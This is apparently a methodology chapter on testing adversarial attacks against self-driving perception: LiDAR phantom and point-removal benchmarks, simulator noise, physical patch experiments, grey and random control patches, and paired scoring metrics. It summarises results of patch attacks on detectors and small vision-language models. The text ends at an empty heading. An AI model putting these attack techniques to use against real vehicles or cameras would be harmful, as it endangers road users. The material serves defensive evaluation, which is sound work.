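A tester can edit an attack into some frames of a recorded drive and leave the rest of the traffic unchanged. Because the recording cannot respond to the system's output, this tests perception but not driving. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents a large benchmark of this kind for attacks on LiDAR. It uses twelve attacked versions of 195 drives, each about 20 seconds long, from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of real driving data. Together, the attacked versions contain more than 460,000 point clouds, each the set of points that the LiDAR measures in one sweep.

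Six of the versions simulate an attacker who injects a phantom vehicle. The researchers copied the LiDAR points of real vehicles from elsewhere in the dataset and placed them ahead of the car, up to 3 metres to either side. The phantom either keeps a constant distance of 15 to 20 metres from the car or stays at one spot on the road, which is 15 to 20 metres ahead when the attack ends. It consists of 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points.

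A phantom should hide whatever is behind it, and real objects in front should hide the phantom. To reproduce this, the researchers divided the LiDAR's view into about 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams, and worked out which points would remain visible along each ray. Without this step, the attacked data would contain combinations of points that no LiDAR could record, and a detector might react to those instead of to the phantom.

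The other six versions delete points in a sector between 10 and 60 degrees wide, aimed at a real vehicle. Each point in the sector has a 90% to 100% chance of being deleted, depending on the sector's width. These probabilities come from earlier experiments with real equipment. The simulated attack also fails in some frames, as the real one does. In all twelve versions, clean frames alternate with frames scheduled for attack in blocks of 32 frames (3.2 seconds).

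An injection succeeds if the detector reports a box that overlaps the phantom with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no reported box overlaps the target vehicle that closely. Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors, and the attack success rate ranged from 7% to 54% for injection and from 50% to 100% for removal. The table gives three detectors' results for the largest phantom fixed to the road and the widest removal sector.

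| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP, injection | Success rate, injection | mAP, removal | Success rate, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 60.7 | 77% |
| MSF, 8 frames | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 71.4 | 54% |
| PTT | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 72.3 | 50% |

PTT accepted half of the phantoms with no change in its mAP, because one false box per attacked frame barely changes an average over every object in the dataset.

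Across the nine detectors, those that resisted removal better tended to be more vulnerable to injection. The researchers attribute this to a common training method that pastes copied vehicles into other scenes, which resembles an injection attack. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by training a detector without the method. Instead, they added a memory module to one detector, which made removal harder and, in five of the six versions, made injection easier. That result is consistent with their explanation.

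Every attacked frame in ATLAS has an untouched original, so the pairing is about as good as it can be. But the removal success rate does not use this pairing. It counts every miss of a targeted vehicle, including any the detector would also have missed in the original frame, so some of PTT's 50% success rate may be ordinary detector errors.

If a detector combines several frames, an attack can still affect its output after the attacked frames end. When the attack removed points from a 40-degree sector, the four-frame version of CenterPoint missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked frame and about 90% once all four frames were attacked. It still missed about 15% in the next frame, after the points had returned. The clean blocks of an attacked drive are therefore unsuitable as the clean condition, because they can include after-effects of the attack. The clean run should be the whole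 original drive, with the detector's memory reset beforehand.

ATLAS may also introduce differences unrelated to the attack. For these multi-frame detectors, the code loads the original data when all the recent frames are clean, but rebuilds the combined point cloud when any of them contains an attack. If the rebuilding itself changes the point cloud, the evaluation counts that change as an effect of the attack. Rebuilding some clean frames and comparing them with the originals would show whether this happens.

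### Simulation

A tester who only needs the perception system's output can avoid most of the noise by freezing the simulated world at each step and rendering it twice, with and without the manipulation. If the scene plays out twice instead, the runs need fixed random seeds, a fixed time step and scripted routes, and ideally a fresh start of the simulator for each run. Both runs should contain the same objects. Adding a poster only to the attacked run may use up a random number that would otherwise have set the speed of a passing car, so it is safer to put a poster in both runs and change only its picture.

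Even then, the runs may differ, because many driving simulators use game engines, whose developers care more about smooth play than exact repetition. Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, by running six scenarios at a road junction 1,000 times each. They recorded each vehicle's and pedestrian's position every 0.1 seconds and calculated its standard deviation across the runs. The table shows the largest standard deviation in each scenario, first for all the data and then excluding both the period after a collision and runs with more than 75% processor load.

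| Scenario | All data | Before collisions, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 7 mm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 9.8 mm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.5 mm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

CARLA met the researchers' 1 cm tolerance only with both restrictions in place. In their initial work, settings meant to make the underlying engine more deterministic had not helped much. An attack that computes its pattern during the drive adds to the load on the simulator's processor, so it can make the attacked runs noisier than the clean ones. Computing the pattern beforehand, or on another machine, avoids this.

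The same initial work shows how easily a tester can miss a rare fault with too few repeats. Of 1,000 runs, 997 were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation in 100 runs.

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) describes pedestrian movement in CARLA as completely random even with the same seed. Chance and colleagues gave their pedestrians fixed routes with a waypoint every 10 cm, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the last row of the table. A tester who needs pedestrians to repeat their movements should fix their routes in the same way and not rely on the seed, which controls only the random numbers. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the algorithms from variation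 in how the computer executes them, and lists physics calculations, rendering and concurrency among the causes of unrepeatable simulations.

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of only 1% to 5% in its own tests, depending on how failure is defined. The rate evidently varies a lot with the set-up, so testers have to measure their own.

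The 2022 researchers discarded their flaky tests, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that few other remedies exist. Discarding them is a mistake in an attack test, because a scenario that sometimes fails without an attack is close to the system's limits, which may be where an attacker would strike. It is better to keep such scenarios and run each one several times with and without the attack. The 2025 paper's remedy is to combine results from more than one simulator, on the theory that a result is more reliable if they agree. This can help expose a simulator's quirks, but both runs of a pair must still come from the same simulator.

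In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) report a CARLA experiment that would have benefited from repeated clean runs. They attacked the cameras of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a single route of 1,130 metres and gave one driving score per setting. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored 74.24, but it scored 100 in three of the nine settings with simulated electromagnetic interference. Transfuser scored 100 when strong interference hit every fourth frame but 21.6 when it hit only every eleventh.

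The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on when the distortion occurs and where in the image it falls. The scores might also vary this much without an attack. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation has some randomness, but we can't tell how much from the published scores. Their largest effect is hard to attribute to noise, though, because Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 when simulated blur affected every frame.

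### Physical scenes

On a road or test track, a car that travels at 50 km/h and records 30 frames per second moves 46 cm between frames, so the frames from two passes will not line up exactly. Matching them by distance to the object works better than matching them by time. The order of the runs also matters, because daylight fades and equipment warms up. Making a clean pass before and after each attacked one lets the tester estimate this drift. If the drift is steady, comparing the attacked result with the average of the two clean results cancels it.

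Fixing exposure and white balance keeps the camera from adjusting differently in the two conditions. But many real cameras adjust automatically, so a bright patch can darken the rest of the picture, which may be part of how the attack works. Fixed settings are better for studying the pattern itself, and automatic ones are better for estimating the effect on a real product.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small robot vehicles that follow a track. They ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack in each run. They kept the lighting within 5% and added ten runs with no attack, plus sham runs that went through the attack procedure without changing anything.

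The 5 clean seconds and the 8 attacked seconds cover different stretches of track, so they are poorly matched for comparing steering. The ten runs without an attack are a better match, but the researchers only measured how far the steering in each attacked frame differed from the mean over the whole unattacked drive. A car that steers perfectly will also differ from that mean wherever the track bends. The reported deviation of 0.27 for fake lane markings from a projector may therefore include some ordinary cornering. Comparing attacked and unattacked steering at the same point on the track would remove the effect of cornering.

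In one study, a PGD attack ran on the vehicle's own computer, raising the processing time per frame by 3,360% and cutting the frame rate by 68.5%. Delayed reactions worsen steering even when the camera images are unaltered, so the altered images may account for only part of the steering deviation of 0.42. The researchers assume that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle, so the delay is part of the attack they study. But to test whether the images alone mislead the model, an evaluator should run the same attack computation in the clean condition and discard the result.

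They also report that processing time fell by 6.5% with the projector on. A projector can't make a computer faster, so changes of about that size probably occur without any attack.

### The vase experiment

*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, 2020), a laboratory study, controlled its scenes more tightly than most. The researchers tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2, an object detector. They placed the camera 5 inches (13 cm) from a sheet of Plexiglas, with the vase on the other side in front of a black board. They fixed the camera's position, focus, exposure time and white balance, and attached 2-inch paper patches to the Plexiglas.

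The 20 conditions combined five distances from the vase to the Plexiglas (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 inches), two lamps (halogen and LED) and two placements (central and slightly to the right). Each lamp warmed up for 30 seconds. The camera then recorded 500 frames, and YOLOv2 processed each frame separately.

Three of the patches were adversarial. The researchers used vase pictures from ImageNet to optimise one to lower objectness, the detector's score for whether a box contains any object. They optimised the other two to lower the product of objectness and the score for the class "vase". One of these was made with pictures from ImageNet and the other, the composite patch, with pictures from two datasets. They also recorded the scene with a plain white square of the same size and with no patch. The table shows how many times the detector found the vase in 500 frames with the central placement.

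| Lamp | Distance | No patch | Composite | ImageNet, product | ImageNet, objectness | White square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen | 1 in | 182 | 7 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Halogen | 5 in | 404 | 20 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Halogen | 10 in | 500 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Halogen | 15 in | 298 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Halogen | 20 in | 499 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| LED | 1 in | 0 | 419 | 955 | 500 | 500 |
| LED | 5 in | 500 | 500 | 391 | 500 | 500 |
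| LED | 10 in | 500 | 27 | 0 | 500 | 456 |
| LED | 15 in | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| LED | 20 in | 500 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

At 1 inch under the LED lamp, the detector found the vase in 0 of 500 frames with no patch present and in all 500 with the white square in place. The researchers guess that the square gave the detector some helpful context. A test without the no-patch run would have missed this difference. In the same light and at the same distance, the composite patch in the right-hand placement left only 2 detections. That low count doesn't show that the patch worked, because the detector may have failed there even without one.

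To take account of such cases, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero proposed a score. For a patch $P$ and a set $E$ of conditions,

$$S(P,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{f_{\emptyset,e}-f_{P,e}}{n},$$

where $f_{\emptyset,e}$ is the number of detections without a patch in condition $e$, $f_{P,e}$ is the number with the patch, and $n$ is 500. A score of 1 means that the detector always found the vase without the patch and never with it. A negative score means that the patch helped the detector. The composite patch scored 0.536, the other product patch 0.424 and the objectness patch 0.135. The white square scored 0.241, ahead of one of the optimised patches, partly because any piece of paper in front of a vase covers some of it.

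The score is a difference between two averages, so errors the patch causes are offset by errors it corrects. The score also depends on how well the detector does without an attack. YOLOv2 found the vase in 77.7% of the no-patch frames, so a perfect patch could have scored at most 0.777. The researchers note that a low score can mean either a weak patch or a poor detector.

The count of 955 detections in 500 frames is also inflated, because the detector often reported the vase twice, as an upper and a lower part. Counting each frame at most once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47. The 500 frames show a motionless scene, so they carry much less information than 500 separate scenes would. In the researchers' significance tests, no patch's score differed reliably from zero (p-values from 0.219 to 0.969).

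The no-patch recording came first at each position, so any gradual change in the equipment would have affected only the patch recordings. A second no-patch recording at the end would have revealed such a change. It would also have shown how reliable figures like the 182 detections at 1 inch under halogen light were, since the detector clearly gave mixed results there.

The most serious flaw is that half of the pairs are not matched. The researchers recorded the no-patch condition only with the vase in the center, and reused those counts for the right-hand placement. But placement can matter a lot. Under the LED lamp at 15 inches, the detector never found the vase behind the composite patch in the central placement, but found it in 479 of 500 frames in the right-hand one. For the white square, the counts were 0 and 490. Placement may also have affected detection without a patch. With only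 the ten matched pairs, the composite patch scores 0.582, the other product patch 0.507, the objectness patch 0.158 and the white square 0.285. The ranking stays the same, but all four scores are higher.

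## Adding control conditions for occlusion, noise and placement

If a detector finds a pedestrian in the clean image but misses her when she has a printed patch on her jacket, a well-matched pair shows that the patch caused the miss, but not whether its pattern did. The patch also covers part of the person and adds four straight edges and a block of unusual colour, and the detector may detect the patch as an object. In the vase experiment, a plain white square hid the vase better than one of the three optimised patches. To find out what the pattern contributes, the tester needs a control condition that shows the same scene with a harmless patch of the same size in the same position.

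### What each stand-in isolates

Different stand-ins share different features with the attack, so a careful test uses more than one.

| Condition | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | Clean scene | Covering the object and adding a flat panel with edges |
| Random pattern | Plain patch | Fine texture and contrast |
| Natural image | Random pattern | Recognisable shapes that may compete with the object |
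| Optimised patch | Plain patch | Everything the pattern adds to a blank panel |
| Optimised patch | Scrambled or upside-down copy of itself | The arrangement of the pattern, with its colours unchanged |

To make a scrambled copy, the tester cuts the optimised patch into tiles and shuffles them. Unlike turning the patch upside down, shuffling adds new edges where the tiles meet.

A patch's effect depends on its position as well as its content. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden backdoors in models, researchers attacked traffic-sign classifiers with four kinds of patch: an optimised pattern, a sign that the model had never learned, random noise and plain black. They put each patch either on the traffic sign or in the top right corner of the image, at three sizes. In the corner, the black and noise patches had no effect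 at any size. All three unoptimised patches worked better on the sign than in the corner, and black worked best of the three there. The optimised pattern beat them all in both positions. If a tester put the optimised patch on the sign but the black one beside it, they would therefore attribute to the pattern some damage that a black patch on the sign would also cause.

In a physical test, the stand-in should also use the same paper, ink and fixings as the adversarial patch. A screen makes this easier because the tester can change the image without changing the rest of the setup. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes baseline runs with a blank black screen and with random noise. But a screen gives off light, so a black image and a bright one may change the camera's exposure by different amounts.

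### The controls in the "invisibility cloak" paper

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used a patch of random noise as a control in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, where they pasted patches onto photographs of people and ran YOLOv2 on them. They treated the detector's output on the clean images as ground truth, so its detection rate on those images was 100% by construction. The rate fell to 87% with the noise patch, 78% with a patch optimised only to lower the score for the class "person", and 26% with the best optimised patch. Noise alone therefore caused a 13-point drop, more than half of the 22-point drop caused by the class-score patch.

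Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) used a fuller set of controls in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They pasted patches over the people in images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The controls included a grey patch, a random patch and a crop from a Seurat painting that resembles their most effective pattern. The table gives the average precision for "person" on four of their eight detectors. The last column is for a patch optimised against the detector in that row.

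| Detector | No patch | Random | Grey | Seurat | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, C4 version | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, FPN version | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 23.5 |

The optimised pattern contributes to the drop on every detector, but by very different amounts. The grey patch alone produces 25% to 30% of the total drop on the two YOLO models and 55% to 61% on the two versions of Faster R-CNN. Without the grey row, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the attack.

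The random patch did less harm than the grey one on all eight detectors, and in the TrojAI experiment noise on the sign also did less harm than plain black. A test whose only control is random noise may therefore underestimate the harm a blank panel would do. The Seurat crop did more harm than grey on the YOLO models but less on Faster R-CNN, so no single control is always the most harmful.

Wu and colleagues also tried their patches on the 20 object classes of another dataset, Pascal VOC, to see whether a patch optimised to hide people would hide other things. They included the grey patch to rule out occlusion as the explanation. It does so for television sets, where average precision was 75.4 without a patch, 61.8 with the grey patch and 12.4 with the "person" patch. For aeroplanes the figures were 77.5, 3.0 and 2.0. The grey patch alone removed nearly all of the detector's performance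 on aeroplanes, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the pattern transfers to them. Patches optimised to hide horses and buses lowered average precision on aeroplanes slightly less than plain grey did.

In their physical test, Wu and colleagues photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations. One control was their best poster held upside down, which kept the size, paper and colours the same. The upside-down poster performed poorly, which is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to the particular pattern rather than to any busy, colourful poster.

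### Random noise for pixel attacks

A small change to pixel values adds noise to the image but doesn't cover anything. A detector may make mistakes on noisy images even without an attacker, so the tester uses the same code to add random noise of the same size as a control. The comparison shows how many of the errors any disturbance that large would have caused.

Noise can stay within the attack's budget $\epsilon$ and still be smaller than the attack's perturbation. Attacks such as PGD tend to push many pixels to the limit of the budget, while noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ has a root-mean-square size of only $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,\epsilon$. Setting each value to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, with equal probability, is a fairer match for an attack that uses the whole budget. The tester can also shuffle the attack's own perturbation values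 among the pixels, which preserves their size, or flip the perturbation upside down, which also preserves its smoothness. Several random draws per image are better than one.

Random noise usually does far less than an attack of equal size, and a rough calculation explains why. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value $j$. For small changes, the most harmful perturbation within the budget and a typical coin-toss perturbation change the loss by about

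$$\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}|g_j| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j^2}$$

respectively. If all the $g_j$ are of similar size, the first is $\sqrt{d}$ times the second. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $d$ is 150,528 and the ratio is about 388. The random changes mostly cancel out, while the attack's changes all push the same way.

If noise of the same size as the attack also makes the system fail in many cases, the system has a problem with ordinary sensor noise. The calculation for noise doesn't apply to patches because they replace pixels entirely, which is one reason control patches often degrade performance.

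### The aerial vehicle study

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches meant to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector in aerial images. They digitally placed a patch on the car's roof, in three strips around the car, or in two strips along its sides. Their control was a random pattern in the same places. They reported mAP and the average percentage drop in each car's objectness score.

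| Placement | mAP, clean | mAP, random | mAP, optimised | Objectness reduction, random | Objectness reduction, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 56.22 | 20.01 | 5.98 | 29% | 73% |
| Around the car | 56.22 | 27.28 | 7.46 | 21% | 86% |
| Two sides | 56.22 | 39.65 | 10.85 | 16% | 67% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, not occlusion or placement, cause most of the damage. The objectness scores support this conclusion, since the random pattern produces at most 40% of the reduction. But the mAP figures contradict it for two of the three placements. The random pattern produces 72% of the mAP drop on the roof and 59% around the car, compared with 37% at the sides.

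The two measures can disagree because mAP also falls when the detector draws boxes in the wrong place or reports objects that don't exist. This may be what happened with the strips around the car, which lie on the road and should not cover the car, yet random strips lowered mAP by 29 points. A record of each car and each false box would show whether the detector missed the cars or mistook the strips for objects.

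Woo and Lee take their physical results from an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). When optimised patches were printed and laid on or around real cars, the average objectness score fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, placement and light. These physical tests had no printed control. In the digital version of the car park scene, a random pattern on the roof reduced objectness by 51% and the optimised one by 88%. In the real car park, the score for one white car fell by only 25% with the optimised patch on its roof, and a random print might have reduced it as much.

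### When the detector reports the patch itself

Some patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, for example to make a car brake. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,011 photographs of 60 such patches, taken by 20 volunteers in public places. Each patch targets one of three detectors and one of ten classes, such as "bottle" or "person".

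The photographs also contain real objects that the dataset does not label. To avoid counting detections of these objects as successes, the researchers require a box to overlap the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and to have a confidence above 0.30. The overlap threshold is low because patches often produce many small boxes. The researchers also discard any box more than twice the size of the patch, since it probably belongs to something behind the patch, such as the bench it is lying on.

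This rule excludes errors elsewhere in the picture, but it can't show whether the pattern or the card itself caused a detection. When Braunegg and colleagues counted any label as a success, square patches were often detected as kites and round ones as doughnuts. A plain bright square might be labelled a kite too, but APRICOT has no photographs of plain patches to check this. Detections with the attacker's intended label are better evidence, because a blank card is unlikely to look like a bottle, but they are much rarer. Faster R-CNN detected something at 43% of the printed patches made for it, but gave the intended label at only 17%. In the nine photographs that showed those patches at a severe angle, it detected something at seven patches and never gave the intended label. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the shape and colour of the card often caused the detections.

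Defences need controls as well. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find adversarial patches, and it reached an average precision of 0.943 on APRICOT. When they trained it on patches of random noise instead, it reached 0.936. The detector had evidently learned mainly to spot colourful cards, so it would raise false alarms in a street full of posters.

### Does the attacker get the occlusion for free?

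It is fair to object that a safety test should not subtract the failures a blank patch would also have caused. An adversarial patch hides part of the wearer's body, and a car that fails to detect the wearer is equally dangerous whether the pattern or the occlusion was responsible.

For estimating risk, it shouldn't. Let $p_{\text{clean}}$, $p_{\text{control}}$ and $p_{\text{attack}}$ be the error rates in the three conditions. Then

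$$\underbrace{p_{\text{attack}}-p_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{(p_{\text{control}}-p_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{effect of the stand-in}} \;+\; \underbrace{(p_{\text{attack}}-p_{\text{control}})}_{\text{pattern-specific effect}}.$$

Suppose a detector misses none of 100 pedestrians in clean images, 30 when each wears a grey patch and 50 when each wears an optimised one. The optimised patch's total effect is 50 percentage points, which is the relevant figure for judging how much more dangerous the patch makes the road. The threat model also supports using the total effect, because an attacker who may attach any printed panel of a given size may also attach a blank one, and will do so wherever the blank one works better.

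A defence that recognises adversarial patterns can prevent at most the 20 points that depend on the pattern. The other 30 would also occur if someone held a grey shopping bag in the same place, and the remedy for those is to train the detector on partly hidden people. The pattern-specific effect is the right figure for a claim that one optimisation method is better than another, or that a detector has a weakness only an optimised pattern can exploit. A report should give both effects.

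### The edge-model study of October 2026

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, build the control into the score. They compare five vision-language models with six object detectors. The vision-language models are small enough to run on "edge" hardware, meaning the computer inside a camera, robot or vehicle, and can return a bounding box for a request like "locate the person". Three of the detectors recognise a fixed list of classes, and three accept class names as text.

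Every image contains exactly one person. The researchers optimised a separate patch against each of the eleven models on 1,324 images, with full access to the model. They tested each patch on 331 other images from the same sources and on 999 street images from the Waymo Open Dataset. They pasted the patch over the centre of the person, with a side half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. If the box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 8% of it. The control is a grey patch of the same size in the same place.

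A model is correct if a box that it reports overlaps the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. Let $G$ be the set of images on which the model is correct with the grey patch, and let $f_i$ be 1 if it fails on image $i$ with the optimised patch and 0 otherwise. The conditional attack success rate, or cASR, is

$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i .$$

If grey causes errors on 40 of 100 images, and the optimised patch causes errors on the same 40 plus 30 more, the attacked error rate is 70% and the simple difference from grey is 30 points. The cASR is 50%, or 30 of the 60 images without errors under grey. Liang and colleagues prefer it to the simple difference because the attack cannot add errors on the 40 images where grey already causes them.

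They then divide the failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model returns no usable box. In a substitution, its box fits the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. In a displacement, its box fits neither the person nor the patch. The table gives the results as percentages of each model's own set $G$.

| Model | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | cASR, Waymo | Omission, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
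| *Detectors, fixed classes* | | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| *Detectors, classes as text* | | | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
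| *Vision-language models* | | | | | | |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

Failure rates range from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models and from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not guarantee a lower failure rate. The kind of failure depends largely on the output format. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin a box with a special token, and an attack that suppresses this token removes the box. The other three models write the coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box, so the attack can only move it. On the Waymo images, though, most of InternVL3-2B's failures were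 displaced boxes.

Liang and colleagues consider omission the least dangerous kind of error because, they argue, an empty output shows that the model has failed. That is true in their test, where every image contains a person. On a road, an empty output is also correct when nobody is there, so a planner needs another sensor or an earlier frame to distinguish a correct empty output from a missed person.

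The low scores also need to be interpreted with caution. The attack on the vision-language models makes the start of a box less likely, which suits the two models that have a special token for it. An attack aimed at the coordinates might do much better against the other three. MiniCPM-V 4.6 looks like the most robust model, but rewording the request raised its cASR from 9.2% to 42.7% with the same patch. The detectors' scores also depend heavily on the minimum confidence. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased GDINO-Base's score from 3.6% to 77.4%.

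"Physical" in the title refers to the threat model. The researchers pasted every patch in digitally and never printed or photographed one. They made only one optimised patch per model, so the effect of the random starting pattern on the scores is unknown. Because the only control is a grey square, the cASR measures everything the pattern adds to a blank square, including any effect of simply having a texture.

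### Images that the control removes

Scoring only the images that the model gets right with the grey patch excludes some images on which the attack would do harm. On the Waymo set, MiniCPM-V 4.6 was correct on about 510 of 999 clean images and on 366 with the grey patch. The grey patch therefore turned at least 144 correct answers into wrong ones, and none of these count towards the cASR of 9.6%, which is about 35 failures among the 366. If the optimised patch also causes an error wherever the grey patch does, the number of correct images falls from 510 to 331, a loss of 35%, but a buyer who read only the cASR would think the patch nearly harmless.

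InternVL3-2B shows the opposite problem. It was correct on about 276 clean Waymo images but on 305 with the grey patch, perhaps because the square draws attention to the person. The model therefore gets at least 29 of those 305 images wrong when they are clean. Liang and colleagues write that conditioning on grey keeps a model's baseline errors out of the cASR, but a failure on one of these 29 under attack may be a baseline error. The solution is to record the clean, grey and attacked results for every image and publish how many images show each of the eight possible combinations. Readers can then calculate the total effect, the pattern-specific effect and the harmful flips.

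Comparing models adds a further difficulty, since each model's cASR covers a different set of images. Imagine that model A survives the grey patch on 90 images, 50 easy and 40 hard, while model B survives it only on the 50 easy ones. The optimised patches then break the following:

| | Easy images | Hard images | cASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 50 | 20 of 40 | 28% |
| Model B | 8 of 50 | None in the set | 16% |

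Model B scores better than Model A, although it does worse on the easy images and fails on the hard ones even with a grey patch. On the 50 images that both models handle correctly with the grey patch, A fails on 10% under attack and B on 16%, which reverses the ranking.

A fair comparison therefore also reports the cASR on the common set, which contains only the images that every model gets right with the control. For the eleven models on Waymo, this set can contain at most the 305 images that InternVL3-2B gets right, and it may be much smaller. It will also consist mostly of easy images, because an image is excluded if even one weak model gets it wrong. If one model shrinks the set drastically, the tester can compare the others without it or compare the models two at a time. The tester should also report each model's total effect on all 999 images, because the common set leaves out many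 of the scenes where a pedestrian is hardest to see.

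## Scoring the pairs

A matched pair contains two answers for the same scene, but most published figures report only part of that information. For example, a deterministic classifier might read 1,000 stored photographs of traffic signs, first clean and then with a sticker digitally pasted onto each sign. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such pairs into five outcomes, shown here with invented counts.

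| Outcome | Clean answer | Attacked answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness ($k$) | Right | Right | 780 |
| Harmful flip ($h$) | Right | Wrong | 150 |
| Correction ($c$) | Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Persistent error ($s$) | Wrong | The same wrong answer | 30 |
| Changed error ($w$) | Wrong | A different wrong answer | 20 |

The 150 harmful flips are the errors the attack caused, though some of them would be noise if the classifier's answers varied between runs. In the 30 persistent errors, the sticker made no difference to the answer.

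Changed errors are harder to classify because the attack changes the classifier's answer, but both answers are wrong. Suppose the classifier reads a clean 30 km/h sign as 50 and the same sign with a sticker as 80. The attack succeeded if the attacker wanted "80", but gained nothing if any wrong answer would do. The score for a targeted attack should therefore include changed errors where the answer under attack is the target, and exclude pairs where the clean answer was already the target.

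### Six figures from the same pairs

| Figure | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (780 + 150) / 1,000 | 93% | How often the classifier is right without the sticker |
| Attacked accuracy | (780 + 20) / 1,000 | 80% | How often it is right with the sticker |
| Accuracy drop | 93% − 80% | 13 points | Harmful flips minus corrections |
| Raw failure rate | (150 + 30 + 20) / 1,000 | 20% | How often it is wrong with the sticker, whatever the cause |
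| Conditional attack success rate | 150 / 930 | 16.1% | How often the sticker spoils a right answer |
| Label-change rate | (150 + 20 + 20) / 1,000 | 19% | How often the sticker changes the answer at all |

Someone planning for a road where every sign carries a sticker needs the raw failure rate. But that rate includes 50 signs that the classifier also misreads without the sticker, so it is the wrong measure of the attack's strength. The conditional rate is better for that. The label-change rate doesn't require the correct answers, so a tester can compute it on unlabelled footage.

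Clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and the label-change rate together still do not fix the number of harmful flips. If there were $c$ corrections, the three figures would require

$$h = 130 + c, \qquad w = 60 - 2c, \qquad s = 10 + c, \qquad k = 800 - c,$$

and any $c$ from 0 to 30 satisfies them. The conditional rate could then be anything from 14.0% to 17.2%.

### What papers mean by "attack success"

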